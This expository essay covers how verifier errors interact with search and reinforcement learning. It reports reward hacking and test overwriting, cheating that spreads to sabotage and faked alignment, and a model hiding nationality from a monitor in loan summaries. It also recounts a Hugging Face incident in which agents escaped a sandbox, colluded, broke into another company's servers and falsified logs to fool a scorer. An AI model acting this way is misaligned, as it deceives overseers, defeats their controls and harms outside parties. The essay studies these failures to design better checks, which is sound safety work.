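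The first of these abilities matters for Step 2 of the argument above. If a model needs twenty lines of working to solve a problem, those lines will usually reveal something about its method. A later model that can solve the same problem without writing anything might also produce twenty lines, but they would not have to contain its method, and a grader may see no difference between the two texts.

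Changes in architecture could speed this up. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before writing each word. The safety experts it describes were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not follow models' reasoning steps at all. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

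*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called monitorability fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover asks every leading developer to publish a more specific measurement: how the length of the tasks its models can complete without written reasoning grows as the underlying models get better at predicting text.

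## What search and training do to a check's errors

Suppose a test suite passes every correct sorting function and 1% of wrong ones. If a careful programmer gets such functions right nine times in ten, a function that passes is almost certainly correct. But a developer can instead have a language model write thousands of functions and keep one that passes, or train the model to write more functions like those that passed. Both methods select for passing, so a pass from the same suite can be much weaker evidence that a function is correct.

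### How often a pass is right

Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, t the rate at which the verifier accepts correct attempts, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The share of accepted attempts that are correct is

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

For the test suite above, t is 1 and f is 1%:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Share of passing attempts that are correct |
|---|---|
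| 90% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

A pass multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by t/f, where t is the probability that the check passes a correct attempt and f is the probability that it passes an incorrect one. If t/f is 100, a pass improves odds of 1 to 999 to only about 1 to 10.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of sampling many solutions from one model, describes problems for which at most 1% of the model's solutions were correct. With enough attempts the model will probably write a correct solution, but the verifier still has to identify it.

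If a model keeps writing functions until one passes, extra attempts make a pass more likely but no more trustworthy. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, conclude that false accepts limit the accuracy of this method however much computing power it uses. On two sets of small Python tasks, they found that weaker models had more false accepts, so no amount of resampling would let them match the first attempts of a sufficiently strong model. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10. Easy tasks tend to pass early, so late passes come mostly from tasks the model rarely gets right.

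The share of final functions that are correct also depends on how the tests' errors are spread across tasks. Suppose that on every task 0.1% of a model's attempts are correct, and the model keeps trying until an attempt passes. If each task's tests accept 1% of wrong functions, only 9% of the final functions are correct. If instead one task in a hundred has tests that accept everything, and the other tasks' tests never accept a wrong function, the tests still accept 1% of wrong functions on average across tasks, but about 99% of the final functions are correct.

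### Choosing from a million candidates

As explained earlier, about 300 random tests are enough to bound a single program's failure rate at 1%, but not if the developer picks that program from many candidates. If a million functions each fail on 1% of inputs, about 49,000 will pass all 300 tests.

A function that fails on more than a share ε of inputs has a chance of less than (1 − ε)ⁿ of passing n random tests. With N candidates, the chance that at least one such function passes is no more than the sum of their individual chances:

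$$\text{chance that a bad candidate passes} \;\le\; N(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For a million candidates, an ε of 1% and a 5% risk, this requires 1,673 tests. Ten times as many candidates would require only about 230 more.

The bound applies if the developer settles on the candidates before drawing new tests. It fails if the model has access to the test inputs, or if a search uses a candidate's failed tests to repair those cases one by one.

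A search is safer if it receives only "pass" or "fail" for the whole suite and stops at the first pass. Every result before that pass is "fail", so the results can't help fit the next candidate to the tests. The bound then still holds, with N as the number of attempts. In other cases, the developer needs new tests for the final candidate.

### Search guided by the checker

Some systems use a verifier's verdicts to decide where to search next. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) describes one that looks for Lean proofs by Monte Carlo tree search. A language model suggests intermediate steps in ordinary language and writes complete proofs from each. A step scores higher when more of its proofs pass and when the model rates it well, and the search then concentrates on high-scoring steps. An invalid proof that passes raises a step's score as much as a valid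 one.

They compared tree search with independent sampling on 659 PutnamBench problems. One of their models was DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had earlier got invalid proofs past Lean through the `apply?` bug. For every proof that passed, they had Lean list the axioms it used, and they rejected proofs that depended on a placeholder:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems apparently solved | Solved after the audit | Invalid |
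|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Independent sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

With 32 attempts per problem, tree search produced 7 more invalid proofs than independent sampling, and with 128 attempts it produced 11 more. It also found more valid proofs, and with 128 attempts the invalid share was nearly the same for both methods, at 43% and 44%. Increasing independent sampling from 32 to 128 attempts per problem added one valid proof and four invalid ones.

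Bodla and Yang do not attribute the invalid proofs to the search procedure, and the PutnamBench results come from single runs. In the same audit, they found no invalid proofs from the other two provers they tested.

### When wrong verdicts only slow training

Resampling doesn't change the model, but training changes what it writes next. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Rate or Fate?* that even when the verdicts used in training are often wrong, some errors slow the model's learning without making it worse.

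They analyse GRPO, the training method used for DeepSeek-R1. It draws a group of answers to one task, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and divides the difference by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. Let b be the chance that the model answers wrongly. In the simplest version of their result, b changes at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2 \qquad\text{where } J = t - f$$

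On the left, t stands for training time. In J, it is the acceptance rate for correct answers, as before. The learning rate η and σ are both positive, so the sign of J determines whether the model improves:

- If the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, J is positive and b falls towards 0.
- If it accepts both equally often, J is 0 and training has no direction.
- If it accepts wrong answers more often, J is negative and b rises towards 1.

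The test suite at the start of this section has a J of 0.99, close to the perfect value of 1, even on a task where 91% of the passing functions are wrong. J is high because each wrong function is far less likely to be rewarded than a correct one, but most passing functions are still wrong because there are so many wrong functions to begin with.

The result assumes that a check's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. It also assumes that the model sometimes answers correctly, since training can't reinforce answers that never occur, and that the updates are small and use new answers from the current model. The formula describes average behaviour, so it leaves out the random variation from drawing a small group of answers.

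It also leaves out the penalty for drifting from a reference model. With that penalty and a positive J, b settles between 0 and the reference model's error rate, at a value that depends on J. The check's errors can then lower the final accuracy as well as delay reaching it.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python tasks and flipping some of the verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of separate validation tasks before training:

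| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matched the theory. Training lasted only 1,410 steps, too few to show whether the runs with a positive J would all have reached the same accuracy.

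With J at 0.3, false accepts did more harm than false rejects, possibly because they gave a larger σ, which means slower learning under the formula. At the model's starting accuracy, σ is about 0.44 in the run with false accepts and 0.19 in the run with false rejects.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

A false-accept rate of 1% can mean that every wrong function has a 1% chance of passing. It can also mean that one kind of wrong function, such as a lookup table, makes up 1% of the wrong attempts and always passes. In the second case, training rewards lookup tables as much as correct functions, so the model may write more lookup tables, which would raise the false-accept rate.

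In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a verifier's errors random if they depend only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if they also depend on the task and what the answer contains. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, where a program can determine the right answer, and deliberately added errors to the verifier.

Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid that format. Systematic false accepts did more damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close to the right one, by about step 50 nearly all wrong answers were passing. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from and its accuracy stalled.

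*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) summarises other runs in which the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. The results depended heavily on the word. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of its answers and still mostly did the arithmetic, reaching 64.3% accuracy. With "python", the model wrote something resembling a program and made up its output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier.

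A low error rate before training did not rule out such a collapse. Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier with errors on only one side of the right answer could make training collapse, while a symmetrical version with a higher error rate only made it stall.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the errors. In one study, a language model judge accepted certain stock openings as answers, and eventually 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of one such phrase.

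Their review also includes exceptions to the simple theory of random errors. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate, where J is 0.4. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

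Ordinary gaps in unit tests may be hard for a model to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, weak tests raised the training score by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out tests, and the share of false accepts did not grow during training. Still, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that an audit could identify in advance. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false accepts the audit had predicted.

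Using an accurate verifier on some steps helps with errors that a model can exploit, but it may be needed often. In the arithmetic experiments, training that would otherwise have stalled was only delayed when an accurate verifier was used every tenth step. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

### Shortcuts learned in training

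*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a shortcut that nobody had planted. Models saw descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and had to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains instead of giving a rule. A verifier that checks only whether each train gets the right direction accepts the list.

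To detect this, the researchers rechecked every answer after renaming the trains and cars. A real rule still works, but a list of the old names fails, just as the sorting lookup table fails when the test numbers change.

Each model attempted 1,000 tasks. Models that the researchers classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, never used the shortcut. GPT-5 used it 4 times, GPT-5 mini more than 80 times at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-5 nano 368 times. The shortcut was much more common on harder tasks. The researchers could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models, which also differ in other ways. Some models trained with RLVR, including OLMo-3 32B, never used the shortcut. OLMo-3 32B's successor, which had more of the same training, used it 13 times.

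A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence of the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with identical settings except for the verifier. With the verifier that accepted lists, reward kept rising after about step 250 while the score on the renamed tasks levelled off, and by step 500 the two were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the verifier that renamed the trains, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one small model and one kind of puzzle, but it shows that training with a weak check can lead a model to learn a shortcut, which a better check can prevent.

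Models can also learn to cheat before reinforcement learning starts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied models that could overwrite the test that scored their answers. Gupta and Joshi report that six of the models first learned from example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Among eight models that had not seen the examples, two learned to cheat. The cheating also carried over to other programming benchmarks, although it was less common on the harder one.

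### When rewarded cheating spreads

The effects can go beyond cheating on tests. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments, where it learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its trainers' goals, and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent.

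After ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Three other measures worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last method, called inoculation prompting, stopped the wider misbehaviour even though the model still learned to cheat. This suggests that the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour depends partly on how the model interprets cheating. Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the experiment shows that this spread can happen, but not how often it does.

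Other researchers compared ways to stop a model from learning to cheat. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate fault that let submitted code replace the function that scored it. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. In every training run without a countermeasure, the model found the fault within about 100 steps, and the trained models cheated in about 79% of their answers.

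The main countermeasure was a monitor that flagged suspected cheating. The researchers either subtracted a penalty from the reward of each flagged answer or left the answer out of training. With a perfect monitor, both methods nearly eliminated cheating, and the models solved more problems than models trained without the fault.

Imperfect monitors gave mixed results. When the monitor was right 90% of the time, one run that used penalties still learned to cheat, and its rewards show why. An answer earned 0.5 points for correct formatting and 3 more for passing, and the penalty was also 3. A cheating answer therefore earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if it did not:

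$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest answer that failed earned 0.5, so cheating still earned more when the model could not solve the problem. A penalty of 3.4 would have reduced the average reward for cheating to 0.44, but it would also have taken more reward from honest solutions that the monitor flagged by mistake.

How well a monitor worked depended on more than its accuracy. A monitor that read the model's internal activity was right only 80% of the time during training, yet the model did not learn to cheat in any of the runs that used it for penalties. A language model judge was right only about half the time but caught 85–95% of the cheating. Penalties based on the judge still gave some protection, but they considerably reduced the model's programming ability. When the researchers used the judge to exclude answers instead of penalizing them, the model learned to cheat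 in two of three runs.

A monitor is also a verifier, and training can exploit its errors too. In the runs where the model learned to cheat despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over the course of training. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the monitor was less accurate on long answers. There were too few such runs to establish that the models had learned to evade the monitors.

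Inoculation prompting was less reliable here than in Anthropic's experiment. Once the researchers removed the prompt, some models rarely cheated, while others cheated almost all the time. The two results are compatible because Anthropic tested whether cheating led to other misbehaviour, while these researchers tested whether the cheating itself continued.

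## Checks on the result and checks on the actions taken

A verifier that never accepts an incorrect result could still pass work that the person who set the task would refuse, such as a restaurant booking that an assistant got by cancelling another guest's reservation. It would also pass a correct sorting function that an agent found by breaking into a stranger's account and then submitted.

### Which unwanted means a pass excludes

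A kernel checks only the finished proof, so its acceptance of `sort_correct` is not evidence about what the agent did during the search. A pass rules out only the unwanted methods that would make the proof invalid.

Kang and Kim point out that the same loop can produce proofs and programs for attacking computer systems. A model proposes candidates, and a mechanical check tests whether each proof is valid or each attack works.

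Unit tests can rule out a method of producing a solution only if that method changes what the function returns on the tested inputs. They can catch a lookup table that lacks some of those inputs, but not a working function copied without permission. A rubric grader can apply the criterion "Uses nobody else's code without permission" only if the code or the explanation contains evidence of the copying.

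### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI, quoted by CyberScoop, described as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI scored agents on tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions warned that any other approach would fail, but OpenAI checked only whether the flag was correct.

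ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30–40% of the programs, the specified weakness cannot yield the flag. Agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. Within hours, some had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a model would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had never switched on this check, but the agents, believing it was active, set out to fool it.

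OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They accessed private database records and private code before the company shut them out on 13 July.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. A language model assigned these labels, and METR did not have time to check them closely. The agents' written reasoning shows that many knew the attack was outside their task. At least one refused to take part for that reason.

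The score depended only on the flag, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face could get the same mark as one that did not. Accepting a flag that an agent had worked out from the benchmark's design was a false accept, which unpredictable flags would have prevented. Even with unpredictable flags, the score still would not have reflected the attack, because the damage was on another company's servers. An agent could have captured its flag as intended and also attacked Hugging Face.

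### Taking the means away

Developers can make some actions impossible instead of judging them. A sorting agent with no network connection can't attack another company, whatever its reasons. In iterated amplification, the assisted human could refuse a plan once she understood it, whereas isolation blocks only the actions that somebody thought to rule out beforehand. It also blocks good uses of the network, such as downloading a software library.

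Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got around controls designed to keep them off the internet. They got out through a package repository, a shared service from which they could install software. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown weaknesses. The claim that a sandbox has no way out covers every possible attack, just as `sort_correct` covers every list, so no number of failed attacks can prove it.

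CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now restrict network access during testing, isolate risky projects, monitor more closely and alert staff to problems within 30 minutes. The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

### Reading the record of actions

A log of an agent's commands can reveal methods that leave no trace in the result. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system for writing verifiers automatically. Under its rules, the verifier compares the state of the environment before and after the work wherever that can settle a requirement. It consults the log only for what the comparison cannot show, and it marks a requirement as unchecked if no evidence could settle it. For the sorting task, comparing the files would show whether the agent had changed the tests, but only the log could show whether it had contacted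 another machine. The verifier would probably leave unchecked whether the agent had remembered the function from its training.

The Qwen team used log review during training, as *The Verification Horizon* reports. A monitor searched the record of each coding attempt for suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix, and attempts that matched earned less reward. At intervals, an AI reviewer read new attempts and added any recurring tricks to the list. The averages over three versions of SWE-bench were:

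| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All that passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Someone who saw only the test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. However, the same monitor was used both to train the model and to count the flagged passes. If the model had learned a way to cheat that the monitor could not recognise, the passes it gained that way would appear in the top row. The fall in flagged passes therefore shows only that the model stopped doing what the monitor was looking for, not that it had stopped cheating. An independent review of a sample of the unflagged passes would help to show whether it had.

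*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) lets a similar audit override a program verifier, so a solution that fails the audit gets no credit for passing the verifier. The share of problems solved on one held-out benchmark rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, but the training had other new features, so the audit may account for little of the gain.

A log is useful only if it is accurate. Ding and colleagues note that a reward based on an unfaithful log can credit work that never happened. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents looked for ways to falsify their own records to deceive the scorer they imagined. METR found that parts of about 7% of the records it examined did not match what had run. The falsifications it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

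METR also had only six days at OpenAI's offices to review about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. This was far more than people could read, so METR delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR found no case of Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

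Somebody also has to act on what a review finds. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. According to METR, OpenAI did pause some tests in early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage. The company replaced the package repository with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' messages, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were communicating through the new copy.

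Log review restores the assisted human's ability to object to how a result was produced, as long as the log is accurate and the reviewer understands it. But the review usually happens after the action, so a reviewer who finds that a model stole data can withhold its reward but can't undo the theft.

### Approving each step by foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which rewards each step for how good it looks in advance. The method targets multi-step cheating, where an early step earns nothing by itself but makes a later reward easier to get.

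Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for later rewards. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the step will be. Leaving aside the usual discount for distant rewards, training maximises:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \mathbb{E}[\,r_{i+1} + r_{i+2} + \cdots\,] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + a_i$$

Here r_i is the immediate reward for step i, the term in brackets is the total reward the agent receives afterwards, and a_i is the overseer's approval of step i. If a break-in eventually leads to a high score, ordinary training makes the break-in more likely, whereas MONA credits the break-in only with the overseer's approval of it.

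Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded it for correct tests, regardless of how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, then code that exploited them. For sorting, this would be like testing only the empty list. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on held-out tests, although each step was scored the same way for both models.

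In another setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt. It scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never flagged its summaries. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

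The last setting was a grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box, pushed both boxes in and collected the reward for each, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in only one.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide bad conduct instead of giving it up. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind. The loan experiment only partly supports this warning. The model still hid nationality when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of it, so the concealment in that case did not depend on the monitor's penalty.

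The approval must not depend on outcomes. When the researchers based it on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary, the summaries again carried the hidden nationality, because including it led to better decisions. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a lookup table for the sorting tests or persuading an overseer that a bad plan is good.

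MONA's drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat a champion at Go with the help of a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer who judged the move before seeing its outcome would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited, and advised better monitoring instead. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to give those risks more weight, but Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with language models had two steps, and nobody has shown that MONA works for agents that take thousands.

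Of these guards, step approval is most like the assisted human, who also judges a plan by whether she can see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues cite an early proposal by Christiano as similar. But in their experiments, a language model or a formula gave the approval. People could not have judged every command that 1,200 agents issued, and approving larger steps would leave more room to cheat within each one. MONA also shapes what an agent learns without stopping it from acting, so a developer who wants to veto steps has to add that ability separately.

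### Scalable, faithful and robust

*The Verification Horizon* offers three standards for comparing such checks. A check is scalable if developers can afford to run it as often as training requires. It is faithful if its verdict reflects what the user really wants, and robust if it stays faithful on unusual inputs and against a model that is learning to beat it. The Qwen team argue that most existing checks meet only two of the three:

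| Check | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only to a thin layer of what the user wants | Relatively |
| Language model judges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert human review | No | Yes | Yes |

This is a useful rough guide, though it overrates the judges and the experts. The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study marked some unmet criteria as met, and the maintainers METR recruited would have rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already accepted. A proof checker would score well on scalability and robustness, but it is faithful only to the formal statement.

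The team conclude that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers. Their own monitor, with its growing list of patterns, is an example. They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves as required. This is weak support, because a verifier doesn't have to decide about every program and can reject any that comes without a proof. The better argument is the practical one that people can't write down everything they want, and training leads models to exploit what they leave out.

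The team also tried to collect human judgement at scale from ordinary use. They took conversations between their company's engineers and a coding assistant, and had a model label each of the engineers' messages as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the messages were negative and 3.5% positive. Such feedback comes from the person who wanted the work, but it covers only what that person noticed, so an engineer who receives a working function has no reason to complain about a break-in she doesn't know about.

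### When two checks make the same mistake

Since every check has gaps, developers often combine several. If two checks each accept 5% of wrong solutions, it is tempting to multiply the rates and expect only 0.25% to pass both. For wrong solutions, the correct formula is:

$$P(\text{both accept}) = P(\text{A accepts}) \times P(\text{B accepts, given that A accepted})$$

The last term is 5% only if the errors are independent. If B accepts every wrong solution that A accepts, B adds no protection and 5% still pass.

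Errors can go together even when neither check influences the other, because some wrong solutions are harder to recognise. Suppose one wrong sorting function in ten fails only on very unusual lists. Each check accepts 41% of these and 1% of the other wrong functions, which makes 5% overall. The share that passes both is

$$0.1 \times 0.41^2 + 0.9 \times 0.01^2 \approx 1.7\%$$

This rate is nearly seven times the expected 0.25%. Search and training can raise it further by favouring whatever passes both checks. If all the wrong functions were of the hard kind, about 17% would pass both.

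Checks can also share a source of error. If one person writes both the unit tests and the theorem and forgets about repeated numbers, a function that drops repeats can pass both. Shared code has the same effect, as when a Lean kernel adapted from the official one had the same bug. Two checks may also rely on the same evidence. A second check of the flags would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, just as the first did.

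Language model judges may agree because they learned from similar data. In *The Verification Horizon*, two Qwen models used the same kind of rubric to judge web pages made by eight other models. The judges' rankings of the eight models had a Kendall's τ of at least 0.93 with each other, where 1 means identical rankings, but only 0.71 to 0.79 with people's rankings. This is at best weak evidence for that explanation, because inconsistency among the people would also lower their agreement with the judges, and a ranking of eight models does not show whether the judges made the same mistakes on the same pages.

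Requiring a solution to pass both checks can also reject more correct solutions than either check alone. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of correct solutions and these errors are independent, the two together reject 9.75%.

Developers can measure what a second check adds by running it on wrong solutions that the first accepted. The second check will probably add most when it uses different evidence from the first. In the Qwen experiment, the log monitor flagged about 42% of the passing attempts by the model trained without the monitor. Some of those attempts used copied fixes, which more tests could not have caught. But tests and logs can both fail if the agent gains control of a machine that both depend on. By 13 July, the agents at OpenAI had administrator credentials for the package repository they shared.
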